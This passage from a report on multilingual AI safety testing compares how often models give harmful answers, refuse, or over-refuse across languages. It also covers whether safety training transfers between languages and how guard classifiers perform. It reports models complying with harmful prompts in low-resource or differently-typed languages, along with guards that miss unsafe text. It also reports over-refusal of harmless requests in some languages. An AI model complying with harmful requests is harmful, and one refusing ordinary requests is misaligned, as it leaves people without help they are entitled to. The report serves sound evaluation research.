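ChatGPT had the best average score, but PaLM 2 scored better in its worst language than ChatGPT did in its own. A Bengali speaker would have been safer with PaLM 2, which scored 78.1 in Bengali.

Llama 2 seems to have been much safer than Vicuna, but it had no scores for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. On the eight languages that both models were tested in, Vicuna averaged 78.9, slightly better than Llama 2. So the choice of languages alone reversed the ranking. Leaving out a model's weakest languages raises its average and can raise its worst-language score.

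More recently, Tasawong and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter on translated prompts. On their 0-to-100 scale, it averaged 79.5 across eight languages. In Burmese it scored 58.3, about the same as random guessing, and at its normal settings it flagged none of the 349 harmful prompts. Someone who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that the filter did nothing for Burmese speakers.

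Academic researchers are fairly good at reporting results by language. In Mustafa and Wu's review, safety benchmarks scored higher on this than on any other dimension, averaging 1.44 out of 2. Developers could easily report results this way when they have the figures, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.6 before it switched to pooled rates.

Reporting the worst-language score next to the average would help, but that score is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model answers safely 95% of the time in each of 20 languages, and the test has 100 prompts per language. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 91%, even though the model is equally safe in every language. Adding more languages would lower it further, so a developer could look worse just for testing more thoroughly. Rerunning the test with new prompts in the lowest-scoring language would show whether the weakness was real.

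## How model safety differs between languages

In 2023, GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, where 79% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, according to a study cited in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Researchers came to expect that models would be less safe in languages with less data, which would include most of the languages that developers don't test. If they are wrong, testing only a few languages does less damage than it seems to.

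Researchers have tested model safety in many languages that are missing from developers' published safety tests, including Swahili, Javanese, Punjabi and Yoruba, and the results are mixed.

### Separating the language from the model and the prompt

If a model gives more harmful answers in Swahili than in English, its safety training may be weak in Swahili, every model may struggle with Swahili, or a few of the Swahili prompts may be bad translations. A harmful response rate mixes these causes, and in May 2026 Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them. They tested 61 configurations from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Each configuration was one model at one setting for how much its answers vary. Each answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million answers. The prompts came from MultiJail, the benchmark that *Multilingual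 Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced.

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method for estimating students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of marks. Here the configurations are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer earns the mark. The probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

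| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness | Configuration |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the configuration is in this language than in English | Configuration and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How hard the language is for models in general | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
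| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Prompt |

The function σ turns the result into a probability, so that zero becomes 50% and large positive numbers approach 100%. English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero.

Suppose α is 1 and a model's robustness exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 3. The model then answers safely 95% of the time in English. In a language that is slightly harder for all models (γ = 0.5), the rate falls to 92%. If this prompt also has a gap of τ = 1.5 in that language, the rate falls to 73%.

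The distinction is useful because a large γ suggests that models need more safety training in the language, while a large τ on a handful of prompts may only mean that the translations need fixing. But the data alone can't separate the two, since raising τ for every prompt has the same effect as raising γ. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most of the other τ values were small too.

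In this analysis, prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. After accounting for the overall effect of the language, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft.

Models were also less predictable in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on another. Testing each prompt only once is therefore less reliable in Javanese than in English, and someone who is refused a harmful answer in Javanese may get it by asking again.

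### When English is the weakest language

The results so far fit the expectation from 2023. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in any other language, including the low-resource ones. If language made no difference, English would be the most vulnerable of the ten languages in about a tenth of the configurations, or roughly six.

Many of the 22 configurations share an underlying model, so their results are not independent. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations (a single model at four settings) and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting each underlying model once leaves 6 of 16 models. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, much as the older research would predict.

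Grok had by far the largest reversal that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail. Its harmful response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Grok gave so many harmful answers that it made English the least safe language in the pooled data too. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so the differences between its languages probably reflect relatively few answers.

How a developer trains its models seems to matter at least as much as the language, and a good result in Swahili for one company's model is weak evidence about another's. These results are hard to reconcile with safety simply declining as a language has less data. Speakers of other languages are also not necessarily well protected when the pattern reverses. Even in Bengali, Grok's rate was about twice that of the worst GPT configuration across all ten languages.

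Grok may have looked safer in Javanese or Bengali only because it hadn't understood the request. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check for signs of this and found them in about 4% of the Javanese answers. With those answers removed, English was still 6 points worse. The check was lenient because it counted any engagement with the content as understanding. But the researchers also read 300 prompt-answer pairs from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages, a pattern that is hard to explain as misunderstanding.

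Translation errors don't explain the reversal either. Native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad errors produced some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car had become one about how to warm it up, and models scored as safe on it only 43% of the time. They may have answered the seemingly innocent question and had the answer marked as harmful. Since poor translations tended to make models look less safe, correcting them would probably make models look safer in the other languages compared with English.

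Measured rates of harmful responses depend partly on the grader. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the LLM judge, one GPT-4o mini configuration's harmful response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. The main judge also agreed with human graders less often in Bengali, Javanese and Chinese than in English, although that comparison used only 30 answers per language. Grading errors probably don't account for the gap of almost 10 points between Grok's English and Bengali rates, but they might account for a gap of 1 or 2 points in one of the safer models.

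Zhang and colleagues repeated the study with prompts from XSafety, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to one benchmark. However, eight of the Grok configurations had dropped out of the group that did worst in English, and eight GPT configurations had joined it. So the reversal seems real, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts. Some of the change may also be chance, because each XSafety prompt ran only once.

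Most of the models were small or fast, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and they are no longer the newest. The much larger Opus 4.6 also showed the reversal. It did worst in English in Anthropic's tests, though it gave few harmful answers in any language.

### Predicting a language that nobody has tested

Zhang and colleagues also approximated the case of an untested language. They hid every result for one language, fitted their formula to the other nine, and predicted which answers in the hidden language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer at random, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time, averaged over the languages. Guessing would score 50%, and predictions based only on each configuration's overall safety scored 70%.

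A model that is robust in nine languages is likely to be robust in a tenth, and a prompt that is hard to answer safely in English tends to be hard in other languages. Models that refused one type of harm also tended to refuse others, so even a narrow test gives some evidence of how a model behaves in general. These patterns are probably the study's best evidence for the view that testing a few languages is enough.

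But the 87.5% measures only how well the formula ranks answers. It could rank them perfectly and still predict only half the actual number of harmful answers, because γ for the hidden language is unknown. The prompt-specific gaps are also unknown. Including τ improved predictions considerably when the formula was given some results in a language, but made no difference when it was given none. The hidden language also always contained the same prompts as the others, in translation, so predicting how a model handles an American fraud prompt in Bengali doesn't show that anyone could predict how it handles one about bKash, a Bangladeshi mobile payment service.

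### What 12.8% agreement means

The main result of *IndicSafe* suggests that safety hardly carries over between languages. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Punjabi and Urdu. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

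Agreement among all 12 languages is a very strict standard, so that figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. A model that gets its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would get the same label in all 12 only about 12% of the time. On a looser measure of consistency in the same paper, the models scored between 58% (Mistral 7B) and 85% (Grok 3).

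Using four labels makes agreement even harder. If a model refuses to discuss a religious insult in Tamil but gives a harmless answer in Hindi, that counts as a disagreement, even though neither response is harmful. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls.

Grading errors would lower the figure further. In a sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If these errors were random, even a model that behaved identically in every language would get 12 matching labels on only about 22% of prompts. Translation errors were probably a smaller problem, since reviewers checked 720 of the translated prompts and replaced only 28.

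The researchers capped answers at 200 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which may also have affected some languages more than others. Many models need more tokens per word in scripts such as those of Odia and Kannada, so answers in these languages could have been cut off sooner. The "ambiguous" label included incomplete answers, and Odia and Kannada were among the languages with the most ambiguous answers.

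The share of unsafe answers differed widely between models, from 1.0% for Grok 3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5. Within a single model, the standard deviation of the share of safe answers across languages was typically 4 to 14 percentage points. For a Punjabi speaker, the choice of chatbot probably mattered more than writing in Punjabi instead of Hindi. Qwen 1.5 varied least between languages, but only because so few of its answers (4.6%) were labeled safe.

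All 60,000 answers were to prompts in South Asian languages, so the benchmark can't show how far safety in those languages lags behind safety in English. Several of the models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, are also far behind current ones. Still, the results show that safety in Hindi is an imperfect guide to safety in Odia. Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Anthropic's published harmful-request tests include only one of the 12 languages, Hindi.

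### No unsafe answers in English, 35 elsewhere

In September 2026, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reported a result consistent with earlier findings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) when the same prompts were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

The sample is small, but chance is not the main worry. The 375 answers come from only 75 prompts, so they aren't independent, and the paper's pooled test somewhat overstates the certainty of the result. But English had no unsafe answers, while Tagalog had five, the fewest of the non-English languages, and Swahili and Bengali had eight each. If English and Tagalog were equally safe, all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog only about 3% of the time.

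The grader, a small version of Llama Guard 3, is a bigger concern, because no speakers of the languages checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged 7% of safe answers, as Llama Guard 3 did in Tasawong and colleagues' tests, about 26 of the 35 answers it marked unsafe could be false alarms. The true number is uncertain, because those tests used different languages and answers. If the grader made fewer of these mistakes in English, the model would look safer in English even if it behaved the same in every language. Machine translation may also have added errors, but keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

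*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful Yoruba prompts. The September paper tested the same model in Yoruba and counted 7 unsafe answers out of 75. The two studies used different prompts and graders, and the earlier one translated the answers into English before grading them. The earlier study also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, while the September one counted unsafe answers. Neither figure can therefore be treated as the model's general rate of harmful responses in Yoruba.

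Studies that count refusals tend to report the largest gaps. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four of those languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Vij and colleagues instead had people judge whether the answers were acceptable, and found safeguards only slightly weaker outside English. The studies also covered different languages and models, but part of the contrast probably arises because a model that fails to refuse a request in Yoruba often fails to give a helpful answer too.

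### Safe answers that are no use

If someone asks in Yoruba how to poison a neighbour and the model replies with a few garbled sentences about cooking, a grader who looks only for harmful help will count the answer as safe, which improves the model's safety score. But if a Yoruba-speaking parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach and gets the same sort of reply, the child could die. A test made up only of harmful requests would never include the parent's question.

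*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 small-model answers in Chinese and Hindi that an LLM judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had sidestepped the request because of its language or had produced unusable text.

The same study shows how this can make a low-resource language look safer than English. Across four small models, the average harmful response rate was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. But when tested on whether they understood the purpose of a request, the models succeeded 99.2% of the time in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% of the time in the other four languages. The models probably gave fewer harmful answers in those languages partly because they gave fewer usable answers of any kind.

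This kind of safety can disappear when a developer updates the model. If the next version understands the language better but is no better at refusing harmful requests, it may start giving harmful answers that the earlier version couldn't have written, and anyone relying on the old score would have no warning.

The problem is smaller in more capable models. Among the closed models in the study, real refusals made up 65.6% to 92.2% of the non-harmful answers, depending on the language. A model can also understand a language better without becoming more dangerous. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood prompts well in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that attacks on it seldom succeeded in any of them. It recommends reporting how often a model understood the prompts alongside its refusal or harm rate. This would add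 little extra work to most tests, and it would let readers see whether a model refused harmful requests or misunderstood them.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal can also make a model score as safer than it is. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 12 languages, using local material as well as translated and adapted prompts. It gave each model a vulnerability score, where lower is better. Half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions in which the model picks out unsafe prompts, and half from its direct responses to prompts, so it isn't a harmful response rate. The table shows four of the models in six of the languages.

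| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Thai | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 |

Claude was less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, and more vulnerable in Bengali and Malay. But in Arabic and Thai it was also oversensitive, according to a measure from Ning and colleagues that combines refusals of harmless requests with harmless prompts that the model picked out as unsafe. So its good scores in those two languages came partly from excess caution, which also affects people with ordinary questions.

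Claude's scores warrant some caution. The paper says that a model's average over languages should match its average over types of harm, and this holds for the other eight models. Claude's two averages are 15.5 and 12.0, so some of its results may be missing or wrong. The models are also old, but Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in Arabic on a much smaller scale, with fewer harmful answers than in English and more over-refusal.

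The DeepSeek scores are another reason not to rely on any one study to determine which language is weakest. English was DeepSeek's best language in *LinguaSafe* and its worst in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they certainly used different prompts and scoring.

Over-refusal doesn't simply follow the amount of data in a language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, an October 2026 study of 79 languages, the open model Olmo refused 6.5% of harmless prompts in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, while a Llama model refused 25.0% in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech.

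Some refusals may have little to do with caution. In *IndicSafe*, two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, account for nine of the ten highest refusal rates for harmless prompts among 120 pairs of model and language. Qwen refused 33.6% of the harmless prompts in Hindi but only 16% of all prompts across the benchmark, most of which were harmful or provocative. If it were refusing because it detected danger, it should have refused harmless prompts less often than the full set. Qwen may have refused many of the harmless Hindi prompts because it couldn't interpret them, which would make these refusals another form of the comprehension problem.

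Claude's oversensitivity in Arabic and Thai probably has a different cause, since it was good at recognising harmful prompts in those languages. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training lacked borderline examples in Arabic and Thai, meaning harmless requests that look dangerous. A model trained to refuse many harmful Thai requests but to answer few borderline ones could easily learn to refuse anything in Thai that mentions poison, including a farmer's question about storing pesticide.

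## Whether fixes reach languages that were not tested

If a fix made with English examples also works in Thai and Yoruba, leaving those languages out of the tests does their speakers little harm. In experiments, safety training in one or a few languages has often made models safer in many others. The benefit tends to be smallest in languages the model handles poorly, and developers seldom test in those.

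### How a fix can carry over

Large language models seem to share much of what they learn between languages. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, sentences with the same meaning come to produce similar patterns of activity inside it, whatever their language. If safety training changes how the model responds to one of these patterns, the change can affect every language that shares that pattern.

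*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* tested whether training models in English to avoid toxic text also works in other languages. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained several open models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for the larger Llama 3 8B. The researchers think the larger models improved less because the training adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters.

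To find out why English training worked in other languages, the researchers examined mGPT's 196,608 neurons and found 36 that promoted toxic words and became active before toxic text. Some of these neurons promoted words for the same subject in several languages. When the researchers turned down all 36 by hand, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also reduced these neurons' activity in every language.

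Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least, and they had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The researchers also measured how well they could match a sentence to its English translation using the model's internal patterns. Languages that matched English more closely improved more, with a correlation of 0.73. None of the 17 languages was low-resource, so the benefit in Hausa or Javanese may well have been even smaller.

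Refusing harmful requests may also carry over less easily than avoiding toxic words. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on safety data machine-translated into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo. Training on examples of good answers cut the harmful response rate from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, cut the rates to 66.0% and 78.0%, respectively.

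These models had seen training examples in Hausa and Igbo, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the small amount of text in low-resource languages in pretraining, which would leave the model with little understanding of those languages for safety training to build on. Poor translations may also have contributed. The low-resource figures are also unreliable because they exclude irrelevant answers, and Llama 2 initially gave relevant answers to only about a quarter of those prompts. Current models know most of these languages far better, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

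Lemofouet and colleagues write that few low-resource languages have preference data from native speakers. Mustafa and Wu describe the resulting imbalance, in which models learn many languages in pretraining but get most of their safety training in English.

### English alone or twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested an English-only fix. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had altered to stop them from refusing. The alteration removes the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The researchers then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 European languages. They tested each version on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table shows harmful response rates in percent.

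| Language | 70B, refusals removed | 70B, English training | 70B, 12-language training | 8B, English training | 8B, 12-language training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 76.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Polish | 88.93 | 2.12 | 0.55 | 2.04 | 5.80 |
| Lithuanian | 50.43 | 8.21 | 0.29 | 3.41 | 6.94 |
| Slovak | 72.14 | 13.54 | 0.71 | 3.63 | 9.23 |
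| Slovenian | 73.29 | 19.80 | 1.47 | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.93 | 5.12 | 0.47 | 2.52 | 3.52 |

A developer who tested the 70B model only in English would have thought the problem was solved, even though almost a fifth of the model's Slovenian answers were still harmful. But training in English had also removed nearly three-quarters of the Slovenian failures and almost all the Spanish ones.

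For the smaller 8B model, English training did slightly better on average than training in all 12 languages. When the researchers trained that model on one language at a time, English carried over best, and Latvian and Lithuanian worst. The paper concludes that English training isn't enough, but it bases this on the 70B model.

The comparison also favours the 12-language training because it used 12 times as much data. The researchers trained another version on 17,334 examples in six high-resource languages, six times the size of the English set. After this training, 11.14% of the 70B model's Slovenian answers were harmful. More data seems to have helped, but examples in Slovenian and its close relatives probably helped too.

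Meta had taught both models to refuse before anyone removed the behaviour. Restoring an old behaviour may be easier than teaching a new one, so a fix for a newly discovered failure might carry over to untested languages less well than these results suggest.

### Languages left out of training

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained models to behave in other languages as they do in English. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful request in Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Another copy, the student, receives only the Bengali request. Training adjusts the student until its choice of words resembles the teacher's. The requests have to be translated, but nobody has to write example answers in any language.

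The researchers trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on MultiJail. The table shows failure rates, in percent, for the six languages they left out of training. A failure is an unsafe or unusable answer.

| Untrained language | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | Qwen 3 8B, before | Qwen 3 8B, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
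| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | 69.5 | 53.3 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 67.6 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 16.8 |

Both models improved in all six languages with self-distillation. The training method mattered a great deal for Llama's Swahili answers, more than half of which were still unsafe or unusable after ordinary DPO.

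Qwen's remaining failures in Swahili were mostly unusable answers. In a variant of the method with a similar result, 57.1% of all answers were unusable and 6.7% were unsafe. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English but then couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. Swahili speakers would get fewer dangerous answers, but they would still often get no usable answer.

Self-distillation can only pass on safeguards the model already has in English. If a model doesn't recognise a bKash scam when someone describes it in English, copying its English behaviour into Bengali won't protect people in Bangladesh from it.

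Other researchers have used related methods. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2026) train models to form similarly oriented internal representations of the same request in different languages. *MPO* (2025) trains a model to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as it does in its dominant language. In Qin and colleagues' tests, MPO cut Llama 3's average failure rate from 21.2% to 11.8%. But in *How I Aligned Your Model*, a Llama 3.1 model trained with MPO did slightly worse than the original outside English (3.9% against 3.3%). The two studies used different model versions and graders, so it is hard to say how well MPO works in general.

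*How I Aligned Your Model* also has the broadest test of untrained languages. Its researchers replaced the harmful phrases in English prompts with placeholders, translated the templates, and filled the gaps with harmful or harmless phrases in each language. They trained models on 44 languages and tested them on those and 16 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful response rate fell from 16.0% in both groups to 2.0% in the trained languages and 2.1% in the untrained ones. This is strong evidence that developers don't need to train on every language.

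The untrained group included several close relatives of trained languages, such as Bosnian, Galician and Urdu, which probably made the task easier. But Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives among the trained languages, also improved. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses for those two and for all the African languages in the study. Apertus is an open model developed in Switzerland.

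| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B, before | Apertus 8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | No | 13.7 | 1.7 | 29.2 | 1.5 |
| Georgian | No | 13.7 | 1.3 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 | 9.7 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 | 1.3 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
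| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 2.4 |

After training, Apertus's failure rate averaged 2.3% across the 16 languages left out of that training, but Hausa and Zulu, the only African languages in the group, accounted for almost half of the total. Without them, the average would have been 1.4%. Before training, Apertus was much less safe in Yoruba and Amharic than in Hausa and Zulu. Afterward it was much safer in Yoruba and Amharic, presumably because the training included them. An automatic grader judged all the answers, so some of the remaining failures in Hausa and Zulu could be grading errors.

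Including a language in training didn't guarantee an improvement. The harmful response rate of Olmo 3 7B, another open model, rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic after training that included Amharic data. Olmo may have been too poor at Amharic to give useful answers until the training improved its Amharic.

### Side effects outside English

A fix can also increase a model's refusals of harmless requests more in some languages than in others. The training barely changed Olmo's over-refusal rate in English, from 10.3% to 10.1%, but raised the average in the other languages from 2.7% to 19.8%. The rate rose from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian and from 0.8% to 28.7% in Icelandic, which wasn't in the training data. A developer who checked only English would have missed these increases.

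Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. When human experts checked a sample of the supposedly harmless prompts, they agreed with the label only 65% of the time. But the researchers used the same prompts before and after the training, so wrong labels can't explain the whole increase. The outcome also varied by model. Apertus refused fewer harmless prompts after the training, both in English and on average in the other languages. Llama's over-refusal rate changed little on average, but its score on a maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

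Over-refusal makes some good safety results hard to interpret. The same study tested a Llama model trained on the European refusal data. Its harmful response rate on MultiJail was 0.0% in three non-European languages: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The refusal training may have transferred fully to these languages, or the model may have learned to refuse almost everything. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so its results can't show which happened.

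### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a separate model from the chatbot, so training the chatbot to refuse harmful requests in Tamil does not improve a classifier that can't process Tamil.

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guards on RabakBench, a benchmark they built for Singapore. They started with web-forum comments in Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They turned some comments into instructions for a chatbot and had language models write harder examples. Three language models labelled the 1,341 examples by majority vote. Another model translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by sample translations that language professionals had chosen.

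The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a guard that does badly on either gets a low score. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the guards.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
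|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89 | 68.82 | 39.04 | 2.32 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 | 0.59 | 18.49 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.00 | 68.20 | 63.18 | 6.86 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.37 | 67.95 | 74.30 | 73.56 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.53 | 54.20 | 65.92 | 73.77 |

About 77% of the examples, or roughly 1,027 per language, are unsafe. WildGuard's Tamil score implies that it caught only 12 to 16 of them. Amazon's guard caught three or four in Chinese, which is unsurprising because Amazon's documentation lists only English, French and Spanish as supported. But the guard would have given almost no protection to a company that used it for Chinese-speaking customers.

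F1 is a poor measure of wrongful blocking on this benchmark because so many of the examples are unsafe. A guard that flagged every text would score about 87, higher than any guard in the table. Llama Guard 4 may do better in Tamil than in Singlish partly because it flags more Tamil text, safe or unsafe. Chua and colleagues also found that some guards flagged harmless Singlish idioms as signs of self-harm.

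The comparison between guards in Singlish is somewhat unfair because some of the harder examples were included for fooling one of five guards. The five included Amazon's and OpenAI's but not WildGuard. Tasawong and colleagues also point out that web forum posts mostly reflect how people talk to each other, which may differ from how they talk to a chatbot. Neither problem would explain why WildGuard did so much worse in Tamil than in Singlish.

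Newer guards do much better. Qwen3Guard averaged 82.26 across the four languages and scored 83.26 in Tamil, and gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 81.65. These scores are still below what a guard could get by flagging everything, but they show that a sharp drop in performance outside English is avoidable.

Guards can also improve in languages they weren't trained on. Lemofouet and colleagues report that CultureGuard, which was trained on culturally adapted examples in nine languages, also worked in others and outperformed guards trained on translated English data. They also describe LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore whose performance fell when its makers added naively translated training data. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard for ten Indian languages, still relies on Google Translate for its training data of more than 33,000 entries per language.

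### Harmless messages that guards block

How people type can matter as much as which language they use. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested classifiers on Bengali in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 1.0% of safe prompts in Bengali script but 19.8% of those in Latin letters, and it missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in both. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a classifier, was 76.0% accurate in Bengali script and 63.4% accurate in Latin letters. A developer who tested only Bengali script would overestimate how well either system works for the many people who type Bengali in Latin letters.

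A guard made for Bengali can have similar problems. *BanglaVeilGuard* caught 88.5% of 204 unsafe prompts. But when the researchers put it in front of three chatbots, each combination refused 73.3% of the allowed prompts in dialect or colloquial Bengali. The identical rates suggest that the guard was responsible, though the paper's other figures imply a sample of only 15 prompts, 11 of which were refused. The systems also refused between 43.3% and 46.7% of allowed prompts in Bengali with typing errors and other noise.

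Filters that measure only how unusual a text looks can be even worse. In the CSRT study, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries, probably because ordinary Bengali looks unusual to a model trained on little of it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's good behaviour in a language comes from training in that language or carries over from training in others. Yong and colleagues looked at 20 widely multilingual models and found reports describing multilingual safety training for only five. They cite Meta, Cohere and OpenAI as companies that had made such efforts. Other developers may have done similar work without publishing it.

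Shen and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 had a harmful response rate of 57.0%, compared with 80.4% for the base model. Meta hadn't disclosed which languages its safety training data covered, so the improvement could have come from English examples or from examples in other languages. Without knowing which, nobody could use the result to predict whether a later fix made in English would help Hausa speakers.

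A developer's documentation of a fix may not show which languages benefited. Sonnet 4.6, for example, improved on harmless requests with long justifications, but Anthropic measured the improvement only in English.

The academic paper *How I Aligned Your Model* reports tests of Apertus, an open model, before and after the researchers trained it on Amharic and other languages. The rate of harmful answers to requests in Amharic fell from 31.8% to 1.3%. The paper also compares the original Apertus with version 1.5, a later official release. The average harmful response rate for translated requests was lower in version 1.5, at 1.9% compared with 10.1%, but over-refusal had risen from 10.2% to 25.1%.

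A fix can also weaken later. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that training a model on a new language can make it less safe even if all the new examples are harmless. A company that adapts a chatbot for Hausa speakers could therefore unintentionally undo some of the original developer's safety training.

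## Documented harms in languages with little testing

The failures described so far occurred in tests, where researchers wrote the prompts and nobody was hurt. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Some cases involve people who died, fled or received threats. In others, outsiders audited a product the public was already using and found failures, but did not show that they harmed anyone.

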